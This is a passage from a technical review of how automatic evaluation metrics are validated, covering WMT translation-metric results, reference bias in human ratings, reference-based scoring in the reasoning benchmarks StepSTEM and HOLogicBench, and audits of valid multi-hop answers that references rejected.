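| A | 83 | 62 |
| B | 82 | 60 |
| C | 81 | 63 |
| D | 80 | 61 |
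| E | 50 | 30 |

Among the first four, the metric orders pairs no better than chance. It gets three of the six right, and both r and τ are 0. Adding E, which is plainly terrible, raises r to 0.99. Kendall's τ rises only to 0.4, because the metric orders the four new pairs correctly but still gets three of the original six wrong. Despite the r of 0.99, the metric would not help a developer choose between A and B.

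Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outlying systems often led researchers to falsely confident conclusions about metrics. They proposed comparing pairs of systems instead, and counting how often a metric accepts a difference that the human ratings do not support or dismisses one that they do. An outlier can also make a metric look worse if the metric misjudges it, as when the unusual Arabic entry of 2005 lowered BLEU's agreement with the judges.

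Obviously bad outputs have a similar effect at the segment level. Across all their candidate translations, the three metrics that Kanojia and colleagues used had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with one another, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. For the translations that human raters had scored highest in the 2025 competition, the metrics' correlations with the human ratings were 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. Lower correlations are inevitable here, since these translations had an average rating of 94 out of 100 and their ratings varied little. But a developer who uses a metric to choose among good translations needs it to work in this range.

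### Good at ranking systems, bad at ranking outputs

A metric can also rank systems correctly while doing no better than chance at picking the better of two translations of a single sentence. Suppose systems A and B each translate four sentences, and A's translations all deserve 80 points while B's all deserve 75. The metric gives the right score, except that it deducts 20 points when a translation departs from the reference. A's translations depart from it in the first two sentences and B's in the last two. The metric then ranks A above B overall, with an average of 70 to 65, but wrongly scores B higher on the first two sentences.

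| Sentence | Metric score for A | Metric score for B | Metric prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 75 | B |
| 2 | 60 | 75 | B |
| 3 | 80 | 55 | A |
| 4 | 80 | 55 | A |
| Average | 70 | 65 | A |

The metric ranks the better system higher, with the correct 5-point gap, but it scores the better translation higher for only two of the four sentences. The penalties for departing from the reference cancel out overall because both systems depart from it equally often.

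At the system level, WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which takes into account how certain each ranking is. For every pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value, the probability that the first system would lead by at least as much as it did if the two were equally good. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. The metric's score for that pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, and these scores are averaged over all pairs. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.40, for example, the score is 0.62, even though the metric and the human ratings both put the same system ahead. When Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary pairwise accuracy, the results hardly changed.

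At the segment level, WMT compares only translations of the same source segment, so predicting that difficult passages get lower ratings does not improve a metric's result. Human raters often give two translations the same score, so the accuracy statistic also credits metrics for correctly predicting ties. An accuracy below 50% is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing. The organizers included a control that reads only the source and so gives every translation of a segment the same score. It is correct only when the raters' scores tie, and its accuracy was 19.3%.

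### The WMT results of 2025

The 2025 competition compared dozens of metrics. In 14 language pairs, professional translators had supplied references. The average accuracies of some of the metrics were:

| Metric | How it works | Uses a reference | Systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | AI judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | AI judge (OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
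| TASER-No-Ref | AI judge (OpenAI's o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | AI judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word vectors | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared characters | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Shared words | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained on ratings | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

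AI judges were the best metrics for ranking systems, and the strongest of them used no reference. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which learns from ratings, did best on single segments. Claude 4 was among the best metrics for systems and among the worst for segments, which is the pattern shown in the four-sentence example.

References seem to help even AI judges. Adding a reference raised TASER's accuracy from 0.833 to 0.846 for systems and from 0.499 to 0.549 for segments. MetricX-25, which was trained on human ratings, improved from 0.681 to 0.727 for systems and from 0.524 to 0.539 for segments. These figures measure average agreement, so a reference could make a judge more accurate on most translations and still lower its scores for the few that differ from the reference.

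In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) urged researchers to stop using BLEU because neural metrics were better and more robust. In 2025, however, BLEU beat the neural metric COMET-22 at both levels. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and do not claim to have explained it, but they note that the organizers deliberately chose difficult texts, the segments were longer than before, and the competition covered more languages.

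Part of the explanation is that some translation systems had used COMET or similar metrics in training. When the organizers excluded systems that might have done so, COMET-22's system-level accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770. This matched BLEU's accuracy, which hardly changed. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of the same bias in the competition's automatic ranking, which human ratings later replaced.

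Poor references also changed which metrics did well. Human raters placed the reference alone at the top in five language pairs, but only in the middle of the field in three others, including English to Russian and English to Chinese. The system-level accuracy of BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 was 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the second group than in the first. COMET-22 lost only 0.043, and several reference-free judges gained more than 0.15. The languages differ in other ways too, and those gains suggest that the second group was easier for AI judges to score. But those four metrics still did worse on it, as one would expect if weaker references made their scores less accurate.

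Even when a metric agrees well with human ratings on average, small score differences between systems are hard to interpret. Two systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU points before there was an 80% chance that human ratings would support the difference.

### New references in 2026

The developers of the judge models in the 2025 table have since replaced them several times. WMT (2026) planned to include newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, among the baselines for its 2026 competition. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organizers' findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so smaller models with downloadable weights evidently did well too.

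*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes one entrant, a simple reference-free metric that prompts GPT-5.4 to score each translation without explaining the score or listing errors. The model's extended reasoning is turned off. On English-to-Chinese data from 2025, the metric separated error-free translations from the rest better than CometKiwi and xCOMET did.

The references changed more fundamentally, because people no longer translate them from scratch. According to WMT, the 2026 references are either machine translations that people corrected or translations that a program generated and selected. Kanojia and colleagues built the second type. Human raters scored these about as high as the strongest competing systems when the selection procedure had kept a leading model's translation, and up to 17 points out of 100 lower when it had not.

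Using references written by a language model probably changes which systems are penalized for unfamiliar translations. Older references favored systems that translated like the human translators, whereas the new ones may favor systems that translate like the model that wrote them.

### Expert and crowd ratings

All these figures depend on whose ratings count as correct. For years WMT relied largely on crowd workers, who gave each translation an overall score. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator instead marks each error and labels it by type and severity. A formula then converts the errors into a score, generally subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The annotator doesn't need to compare the translation with a reference, so an unusual but accurate translation should lose no points.

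In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply MQM to the outputs of the best systems from the 2020 competition in two language pairs. The translators could consult the whole document. They ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine output. Some automatic metrics that use word vectors also did better than the crowd workers.

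These reversals affect the evaluation of metrics as well as systems. A metric that rates a human translation above machine output would score higher when checked against expert ratings than against crowd ratings. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also raises the concern that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested them on older, weaker systems, and that telling good translations apart may take more skill.

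Expert annotation is expensive, so most of the 2025 competition used a compromise called error span annotation. Annotators mark the errors without classifying them and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good".

### Raters who see a reference

Human raters might also penalize unfamiliar translations if they see a reference. Organizers have often shown raters a reference instead of the source so that people who speak only the target language can take part.

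In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (2016), Marina Fomicheva and Lucia Specia had people rate the same machine translations against different human references. They found that the ratings depended on which reference the rater had seen, and concluded that references strongly bias raters. Qingsong Ma and colleagues disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017). They identified possible errors in the earlier analysis and ran a new crowdsourced study with stricter quality control, which found no significant evidence of bias.

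The second study makes a large, general bias among raters less likely, though it could have missed a small one. Raters who understand both texts can recognize a paraphrase, as the judges of the 2005 Arabic translations did. Recognizing that an unfamiliar proof is valid takes more work, so raters of mathematics may be more tempted to rely on the reference. A sensible precaution is to have them judge the solution before they see the reference.

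### Trained metrics on unfamiliar material

A metric trained on human ratings learns what good and bad outputs looked like in its training data and may do worse on different kinds of output. Vilém Zouhar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024). They collected expert MQM annotations of biomedical translations and compared the metrics' performance on these with their performance on general WMT texts. On the biomedical texts, metrics trained on human ratings lost more of their agreement with the experts than metrics that match words or that use a language model's vectors without training on ratings.

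The WMT results of 2025 fit this finding, though they do not isolate the cause. COMET-22 learned mostly from ratings of sentences collected between 2017 and 2019, and the organizers tested it on longer passages and several new languages. Lavie and colleagues add that trained metrics tend to reproduce the typical quality of translations into each language in their training data. The metrics are therefore likely to give a low score even to a good translation if earlier machine translations into that language were usually bad.

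CometKiwi, which uses no reference, did particularly poorly, ranking systems less accurately (0.526) than a second control that used only the translation (0.572). So removing the reference does not by itself make a metric fair to unfamiliar outputs. A reasoning metric trained on expert ratings of textbook solutions could undervalue other methods even without a reference.

### A test for reasoning metrics

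Agreement with experts over all solutions can conceal a severe penalty if valid alternatives are rare. Suppose that 90% of valid solutions follow the reference and 10% do not. For every valid solution, researchers check whether a metric scores it above an invalid solution to the same problem. Two imaginary metrics might give these results:

| Valid solutions | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reference (90%) | 95% | 90% |
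| Depart from it (10%) | 40% | 85% |
| All | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The overall figures are identical, but metric 1 usually scores a valid alternative below a wrong solution. Researchers therefore need to measure agreement with experts separately for valid solutions that follow the reference and those that do not.

Each group of valid solutions should be compared with invalid ones, because experts would give nearly all the valid solutions full marks, leaving too little variation for a useful correlation within each group. The invalid solutions should be similar for both groups, and some should be near-copies of the reference, such as the handshake solution that multiplies 10 by 10. If most of them are gibberish, both groups will easily outscore them, for the same reason that system E raised the correlation to 0.99. Each comparison should also be between solutions to the same problem, since unusual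 methods may be more common on hard problems.

Among solutions that experts rate equally, the difference between the metric's average scores for the two groups is the penalty for departing from the reference. Multiplying this penalty by the difference in how often two systems produce valid alternatives gives the distortion in the gap between their scores. In the earlier example of two equally reliable systems, the penalty was 0.4, and valid alternatives made up 8% of A's solutions and 40% of B's. The distortion is therefore 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.08) = 0.128, which is A's entire lead. Von Däniken and colleagues grouped outputs by system. Grouping them by route would show how much of a metric's unequal treatment of systems comes from the reference.

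The experts should judge whether each solution is valid without seeing the reference, and someone else can then label its route. The labeling should follow a clear rule, such as Yang and colleagues' test of whether the decisive move differs.

The test also needs enough valid alternatives. If a metric wrongly fails 20% of them, a sample of 50 gives an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a sample of 200 cuts the margin to about half that. If only one valid solution in ten departs from the reference, researchers would need about 500 randomly collected valid solutions to find 50 alternatives, so it makes more sense to look for them deliberately. For a trained metric, some of the alternatives should use methods that are rare in or absent from its training data.

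## Comparing reasoning steps with worked solutions: StepSTEM and HOLogicBench

StepSTEM and HOLogicBench, two benchmarks from 2026, score reasoning with two methods borrowed from translation. Both use vectors to measure similarity of meaning, and for problems with more than one reference, they take the best match, so that valid alternatives lose fewer marks. Solutions still lose marks for departing from the references, partly because of differences in how much a model writes down and whether it draws pictures.

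### Similarity between steps

ROSCOE, the set of metrics that Golovneva and colleagues published in 2022, brought vector similarity to reasoning. The formula behind its alignment score can compare a step hᵢ with any text t made up of sentences or steps t₁ to t_K:

align(hᵢ → t) = [1 + max over j of cos(hᵢ, tⱼ)] / 2

When t is a worked solution, this gives the reference-based scores for alignment and redundancy. The missing-step score reverses the comparison, checking each reference step against the solution being scored. But the researchers did not assume a worked solution would exist, so by default t is the problem itself. The average over all steps then measures "faithfulness", which should fall if a solution misreads the problem or strays from it.

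The score for hallucination uses both texts. For each step it calculates

[1 − align(hᵢ → problem)] × [1 − align(hᵢ → reference)]

and subtracts the largest of these products from 1. A step with an alignment of only 0.5 with the reference but 0.9 with the problem costs 0.05, so an unfamiliar step does little harm if it stays close to the problem. A step that introduces a new idea may resemble neither text.

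To test the metrics, Golovneva and colleagues planted errors in worked solutions and checked whether the damaged versions scored lower than the intact ones. They used Somers' D, which equals 1 if every intact solution outscores every damaged one and 0 if the metric does no better than chance. On competition mathematics, ROSCOE's alignment scores reached about 0.94 without a reference, against 0.12 for BERTScore. On real model solutions to grade-school problems, in which experts had marked the errors, they reached 0.39 to 0.50. The planted-error test cannot show whether the metrics penalize valid alternatives, because every correct solution in it was itself a reference.

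*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) later reported worse results for ROSCOE's alignment scores, with values of D between −0.10 and 0.17 against human judgments on four datasets. Both sets of figures may be somewhat slanted, because the 2026 paper was proposing a rival metric and Golovneva and colleagues had reported the highest correlation over all types of error. Neither set suggests that the scores are dependable for individual solutions.

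### Checking steps without a reference

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) objected that reference-based evaluation depends on the worked solutions someone has collected, which may not be the only ones. Their alternative, ReCEval, treats a solution as an informal proof and checks each step for correctness and informativeness.

A step is correct if its conclusion follows from the premises stated in it and does not contradict the problem or any earlier conclusion. Language models estimate how likely each of these is. A step is informative if it makes the solver's answer easier to predict:

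gain = log P(answer | earlier steps and this step) − log P(answer | earlier steps)

Suppose a model gives the answer 45 a probability of 0.2 before reading "the others add 8, 7, ..., 1" and 0.8 afterwards. The gain is log 4, or about 1.4, so the step counts as useful even though nothing in the reference resembles it. On each measure, the whole solution gets the score of its worst step.

The formula uses the solver's own answer, so ReCEval doesn't need the correct one, but this means a false step can score as highly informative. Writing 10 × 10 = 100 makes the wrong answer, 50, easier to predict. Only the correctness check can catch the mistake, and that check was far from reliable. For the overall quality of solutions to grade-school problems, Prasad and colleagues raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.36. Dropping the reference removes one source of false negatives, but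 the program that replaces it has to judge the mathematics correctly.

### How StepSTEM aligns two solutions

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* introduced StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems in engineering, science and mathematics. Each problem includes an image that the solver needs or that makes the solution much shorter. The worked solutions average 4.0 steps in text and 3.3 in images.

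To compare the text steps, a program first estimates the similarity M(i, j) between each reference step i and each solution step j, using the strength of the connections that a small language model makes between their words. It then pairs up steps. It may skip a step, but the pairs have to stay in order. Dynamic programming finds the best set of pairs by solving smaller versions of the problem first. In its standard form, the best total similarity for the first i reference steps and the first j solution steps, D(i, j), is the largest of:

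- D(i − 1, j), which skips reference step i
- D(i, j − 1), which skips solution step j
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + M(i, j), which pairs the two steps

The text score is the average similarity of the chosen pairs. Take a handshake solution that merges the last two steps of the reference, with these imaginary similarities:

| Reference step | "Each of 10 people has 9 partners" | "10 × 9 / 2 = 45" |
|---|---|---|
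| Each of 10 people has 9 partners | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Multiply: 10 × 9 = 90 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Halve: 90 / 2 = 45 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The best total is 0.9 + 0.8, which skips the multiplication and gives an average of 0.85, so the solver loses almost nothing for combining two steps. The alignment penalizes a different method much more. If the best pairs for the solution that adds 9 + 8 + ... + 1 have similarities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, it scores 0.47.

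An AI judge provides a second score by reading the whole solution and deciding which key points of the reference it covers. For text, the judge is told to accept an equivalent formula, a point that a later line implies, or the same conclusion reached by another valid path, and to give credit when uncertain. This helps a valid alternative solution to the extent that it reaches the same intermediate results as the reference.

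With L for the alignment score and G for the coverage score, each as a combination of text and image steps, the process score is

S = √[(L² + G²) / 2]

StepSTEM calculates S separately for each reference and keeps the highest value, so a solution cannot earn points by combining matches from several references.

### Two ways to find an angular momentum

One problem asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point A. A mass m at position **r**, rotating with angular velocity **Ω**, has velocity **Ω** × **r** and angular momentum m**r** × (**Ω** × **r**). One reference solution calculates the angular momentum of each mass and adds the results. The other first builds the inertia tensor, a 3-by-3 matrix that depends only on the masses and their positions, then multiplies it by **Ω**.

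Both methods must give the same vector. For a single mass of 1 at (1, 0, 1) with **Ω** = (0, 0, 1), the velocity is (0, 1, 0), and the second cross product gives (−1, 0, 1). The tensor method gets the same vector from the matrix's third column, whose entries are −xz, −yz and x² + y², without calculating a velocity. A marker with only the cross-product solution would find few of its steps in the tensor solution.

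GPT-5.4 with image generation followed the cross-product solution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the tensor solution. Both got the right answer, with match scores of 0.65 and 0.70 respectively. Qwen3.5-122B began much like the tensor solution but lost part of one component of the vector, and scored 0.36. With both references available, the two valid solutions scored higher than the faulty one.

Most problems have no such protection, since only 72 of the 283 have a second solution, and 14 of those have a third. The experts found a second solution for 34 of 111 engineering problems but for only one of 30 in mathematics. Yang and colleagues found an average of 2.7 strategies per problem in competition mathematics, so it seems unlikely that the other 29 mathematics problems have just one solution. *MAMath-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI models, has the same shortage, with multiple solution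 paths for 63 of 800 samples.

The experts also used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to generate alternative strategies, and kept those that were correct and clearly different. Both models are among those tested, so the references may cover their usual methods better than other models' methods.

For problems with several references, *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* plots the gap between each model's scores against the best-matched and worst-matched references. The paper calls the differences substantial but gives no figures. The gap overstates how much a second reference raises scores on average, because the only reference in a single-reference benchmark would not always be the worst match. If that reference were picked at random from two, a solution would score lower by half the gap, on average, than it would with both available. With second references for about a quarter of the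 problems, a gap of 20 points would then change the overall average by about 2.5 points.

### Marks for drawing

A solution can be unfamiliar in its format as well as its method. StepSTEM gives a solution without images zero for every image step in the reference, and it instructs the AI judge that text alone cannot cover an image step. Roughly 45% of the reference steps are images, so a text-only model can get a combined score of at most about 55 on a typical problem.

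| System | Draws images | Correct written answers | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 38.29% | 38.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 38.29% | 37.87 |
| GPT-5.4 with image generation | Yes | 33.21% | 71.52 |
| Bagel | Yes | 4.83% | 47.38 |
| Janus-Pro | Yes | 0.37% | 40.99 |

Janus-Pro correctly answered only one of the 269 problems with written answers, but its process score is higher than those of the two models with the most correct answers. The effect is just as strong for GPT-5.4 with image generation, whose solutions with wrong answers average 68.81, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions with right answers average 42.86.

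On the text steps alone, however, Gemini's correct solutions score higher than GPT-5.4's incorrect ones, averaging 71.26 for alignment and 87.27 for coverage, compared with 54.79 and 68.84. Combining these averages with the same formula gives about 80 for Gemini and 62 for GPT-5.4, so the missing images are enough to reverse the order.

StepSTEM requires images because models often rely on the wording of a problem and neglect the picture, and a correct final answer doesn't show whether a model used the visual evidence. It treats the inability to draw intermediate diagrams as a real limitation, and scoring it as one is fair in a test of reasoning in both words and pictures.

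But a solver who needs to read an image doesn't necessarily need to draw one. The solver can take the angles and distances from a diagram, state them in words and derive the answer without an error. If the process score is used to measure validity, it produces a false negative for every such solution. This would be easy to avoid by reporting the text and image scores separately, as the paper's more detailed results do, and not ranking text-only models by the combined score.

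The combined score works much better for comparing similar systems. The five text-only models rank in the same order by process score as by accuracy, except that the top two tie on accuracy. The four open-source models that draw also rank in the same order on both measures. BLEU had the same weakness. It was usable for comparing translation systems of one type but misleading across types, as with statistical systems and Systran.

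Expert ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores, but the experts were also counting reference steps. For 20 problems, three experts counted how many reference steps a solution covered in order before missing one, then divided by the total number of reference steps. An expert would also give zero to a valid alternative that departs from the reference at the first step, unless it matched another reference, so this agreement cannot show that valid alternatives get fair scores.

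### Enumerating every minimal derivation

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HOLogicBench*, used a program rather than experts to find alternative solutions. They built 1,379 cases in which a model has to apply legal or financial rules, including rules about other rules, such as an exception that modifies a travel policy. They also wrote the rules in a formal language for the proof assistant Isabelle, so the program could verify each answer and list the ways to justify it.

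The program works backward from the verified answer, looking up the alternative sets of premises that would justify it. For example, either part is enough to justify "A or B", but "A and B" needs both. The program repeats this for every premise until it reaches the facts of the case, then combines the choices in every possible way.

Suppose a policy reimburses a ticket if the traveler has a receipt and either a signed contract or a manager's approval. A traveler with all three documents has two minimal derivations, one using the receipt and the contract and the other using the receipt and the approval. A derivation that cites all three documents is valid but not minimal. A claim covering three such tickets has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal derivations.

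This multiplication helps explain why the average case has 192 derivations. The average is about 5 for cases that depend on the priority of one policy over another, and 788 for cases in which one policy modifies another. Many of the alternatives differ only in the facts they cite, so the 192 derivations may represent far fewer methods.

The program discards a derivation if another one uses the same named rules with fewer facts, or the same rules and facts in fewer steps. It can compare derivations only once they are complete, because a part that uses an extra fact may still be the best choice if the rest of the derivation needs that fact anyway.

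Wu and colleagues proved that the program finds every minimal derivation and nothing else. The theorem applies only if the program runs to the end and the network of possible justifications is finite, contains no circular arguments, and faithfully represents the permitted ways of applying the rules and their order of priority. It does not cover translating the original rules into formal ones or the derivations into English.

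So the list is complete only for the kinds of step that the researchers allowed. If the permitted steps for the handshake problem were counting partners, multiplying and halving, the list would include every minimal version of that solution but not the solution that adds the numbers from 9 down to 1. The list also leaves out, by design, valid derivations that include an unnecessary check.

### Similarity scores on HOLogicBench

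Wu and colleagues compared the outputs of 16 model configurations with all the references and kept the best match, first using BERTScore and then a version of ROSCOE's alignment score. GPT-5.4-Mini had the highest ROSCOE score (0.619) but the lowest BERTScore (0.733), and it answered 46.2% of cases correctly, the second-lowest figure. GLM-5.3-Flash had the most correct answers (66.0%) but tied for the lowest ROSCOE score (0.595).

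A model can reason badly and still answer correctly, so accuracy is an imperfect check on these scores. But if two similarity measures put the same model at opposite extremes, they can't both be good measures of its reasoning.

For a closer look, the researchers selected 500 cases and five models. A program picked up to three references that resembled each output most, and an AI judge, GPT-6-Luna, matched the steps of the output with those of each reference. From its verdicts they calculated:

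- precision, the share of the output's steps that match a reference step
- coverage, the share of the reference's steps that the output establishes correctly
- derivation F1, which combines the two with the same formula as BERTScore's F1

They also counted how many "critical" steps each output got right, meaning steps that appear in every reference for the case. All figures come from the reference with the highest F1.

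| Model | Correct answers | Critical steps | Derivation F1 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 (thinking) | 69.00% | 27.41% | 27.82% | 32.63% | 31.49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.00% | 23.33% | 24.72% | 32.11% | 27.07% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.40% | 23.14% | 23.89% | 28.70% | 26.92% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.20% | 20.52% | 22.89% | 30.85% | 23.69% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 67.00% | 17.72% | 22.64% | 35.89% | 19.87% |

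BERTScore hardly distinguishes these five models, with scores from 75.54% to 76.06%. Derivation F1 spreads them over about ten times that range, from 22.64% to 27.82%. The wider spread is useful only if it reflects better reasoning, and the scoring rules make that uncertain. The judge could label a step "valid but non-reference", but such a step still counts in the denominator of precision and receives no credit, so it lowers precision as much as an error does.

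The judge also lacked information it needed to recognize valid alternatives. It received the output and one reference at a time, without the facts of the case or the full rules, and could accept an unfamiliar step only if those two texts justified it. Three references are also a small sample when a case has hundreds, and the one with the most similar wording may not use the derivation that the model followed.

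### Missing steps or wrong steps?

An audit of different outputs suggests that the models reason better than their low scores for critical steps imply. Wu and colleagues had another AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, look for reasoning errors in 320 outputs from four models, including 80 with correct answers. It found errors in 12 of those 80, or 15%.

The two samples differ because the critical-step scores include outputs with wrong answers, which should score lower. But wrong answers can explain only part of the low scores. GPT-5.4-Mini answered 58.2% of the 500 cases correctly and got 20.52% of critical steps right. If its outputs with wrong answers had all scored zero, those with right answers would have averaged 20.52 / 0.582 = 35%, the highest average possible. Across the five models, this upper limit ranges from 26% to 42%, so more than half of the critical steps in solutions that reached the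 right answer earned no credit on average.

If most of those steps were wrong, an audit should find errors in far more than 15% of correct answers. More likely, models often skip a step or compress several into one. The references average 6,837 tokens (words or parts of words), while the models' outputs average 445. The critical steps include routine logical operations and calculations as well as applications of policy, and a compressed sentence earns credit for several of them only if it justifies each one. Gemini-3.1-Flash fits this explanation well, since it had the largest share of its output match a reference (precision) but covered the least of the derivation (coverage).

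The comparison cannot show what share of the lost credit comes from compression. Only two of the five models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, were also in the audit, and the audit sampled equal numbers of correct answers from each type of problem. Treating the 80 as a random sample gives a range of about 9% to 24%, allowing for sampling error. The audit might also have missed errors. A human reviewer checked 64 of the 320 outputs and agreed with the judge on 57 of them about whether there was a definite error, but the reviewer could see the judge's verdicts.

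A missing step is not always harmless, either. The models were told to reason step by step, and someone whose reimbursement claim fails is entitled to know which condition it did not meet. Deducting marks for gaps can be appropriate for legal and financial decisions. But the resulting score measures how complete the written justification is, and a low score shouldn't be read as evidence that the reasoning was invalid.

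Researchers could test this directly by asking each model to expand its compressed steps without changing its method, then having experts check the longer version. If critical-step scores rose and the experts found few new errors, compression would be the main cause.

### The cost of extra references

Taking the best of several references can raise a score but never lower it. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) states the rule for programs that search for software tools, and it holds for any metric m, solution h and set of references that includes the original r₁:

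max over k of m(h, rₖ) ≥ m(h, r₁)

This inequality does not require h to be valid. In the hand-marked handshake solutions, a step earns one point for matching the reference exactly and half a point if the numbers differ. Suppose the marker adds 9 + 8 + ... + 1 as a second reference. A new solver uses that method but forgets that nobody shakes their own hand, and writes 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55.

| Solution | Multiplication as the only reference | Best of both references |
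|---|---|---|
| 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45 (valid) | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 (invalid) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 (invalid) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The extra reference raises the valid solution's score more than the invalid ones' scores, which puts it ahead of both. But it also triples the score of the wrong sum, which would now pass at a pass mark of 1.5 after failing before.

Some evidence suggests that extra references usually raise the scores of valid outputs more than those of invalid ones. *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023) tested this on questions that programs had written about a text. With extra references, the average BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.227 for questions that people had accepted and by 0.035 for those they had rejected. Bawden and colleagues found a less favorable result in translation, where extra references spoiled almost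 as many of BLEU's rankings as they corrected.

Reasoning may be a less favorable case than question writing, because one wrong number can invalidate a solution that otherwise matches a reference closely. Even with a single reference, reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can score highly. In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three AI judges compare the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model on 40 visual puzzles with versions of a human-written solution. The model had solved only 6 of the puzzles, but the judges' average scores ranged from 6.35 to 8.35 out of 10. The judges had been asked how well the two solutions aligned, so the high scores were not necessarily mistakes, but they are plainly unsafe as a measure of whether the reasoning is correct.

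Whether a new reference improves scoring depends on what it adds. A reference with a new method can raise the scores of valid solutions that previously scored badly. One that only cites a different document for the same rule will help few valid solutions, and it gives every invalid solution another chance of a close match. StepSTEM and HOLogicBench reduce this risk by requiring a match with one complete reference, so a solver can't earn full marks by combining half of one method with half of another.

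Neither benchmark reports how much its invalid solutions gain from the extra references. Measuring this would only require using one reference per problem to rescore solutions that experts have already judged valid or invalid. A developer who uses a fixed pass mark would need that figure to decide how much to raise the mark when adding references.

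## Valid answers that a reference rejected: audits of multi-hop questions and code

Neither StepSTEM nor HOLogicBench shows how many valid solutions lose marks for departing from the references. A direct way to measure this is to recheck rejected outputs and count the valid ones. Researchers have done this for multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, and for code, where they can also run the rejected solutions.

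### One accepted chain of links

In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) gave systems two names and a large collection of documents, and asked how the two are connected. They adapted questions from two existing datasets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. One new question is "What links Jean Hengen to Saxony-Anhalt?", and its reference is the chain of facts needed to answer the original question:

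Jean Hengen → Catholic Church → Martin Luther → Wittenberg → Saxony-Anhalt

A link earns credit only if it matches a reference link exactly, apart from capitals and accents. The original question described the steps of the route, such as the one from Hengen's religion to the man who wanted to reform it. The new question names only the endpoints, which leaves the route open, but only the original route earns credit. For example, the reference chain from Mickey Mouse to Walt Disney goes through Minnie Mouse. One system went through Ub Iwerks, who drew the first sketches of Mickey, and scored zero.

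The researchers compared their own system, ConRAG, with four others. ConRAG looks for paths between documents that mention the same names. Naïve RAG retrieves the documents most similar to the question, while HippoRAG 2, LightRAG and PathRAG search a network of facts extracted from the documents. All five systems passed their results to the same language model, GPT-4o, with the same instructions.

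### Sorting and judging the rejected chains

For 1,000 questions from each dataset, Bänziger and colleagues collected every answer that reproduced no reference link. They first set aside four kinds:

- answers that gave no chain
- answers that gave a chain but denied in the explanation that the two names were connected
- near matches, which contain a reference link under a different name
- chains that did not run from one endpoint to the other

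Of the remaining chains, they removed those that reached the reference's intermediate entity under an alias, linked the endpoints directly, or had an intermediate step that was only a description or that restated an endpoint. That left 631 distinct chains.

Judges assessed these chains blind, presumably without knowing which system had produced each one, using the documents that system had retrieved. They counted a chain as valid only if the documents supported every link, the chain connected the endpoints, and every step was substantive. The researchers do not say whether the judges were people or AI models.

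| Dataset | System | Matched a reference link | Distinct chains | Valid | Validity rate | Matched plus valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | ConRAG | 380 | 80 | 70 | 87.5% | 450 |
| | HippoRAG 2 | 300 | 63 | 58 | 92.1% | 358 |
| | LightRAG | 276 | 59 | 40 | 67.8% | 316 |
| | Naïve RAG | 253 | 64 | 55 | 85.9% | 308 |
| | PathRAG | 238 | 41 | 20 | 48.8% | 258 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | ConRAG | 643 | 61 | 58 | 95.1% | 701 |
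| | LightRAG | 496 | 68 | 61 | 89.7% | 557 |
| | HippoRAG 2 | 489 | 65 | 61 | 93.8% | 550 |
| | Naïve RAG | 369 | 57 | 50 | 87.7% | 419 |
| | PathRAG | 353 | 73 | 48 | 65.8% | 401 |

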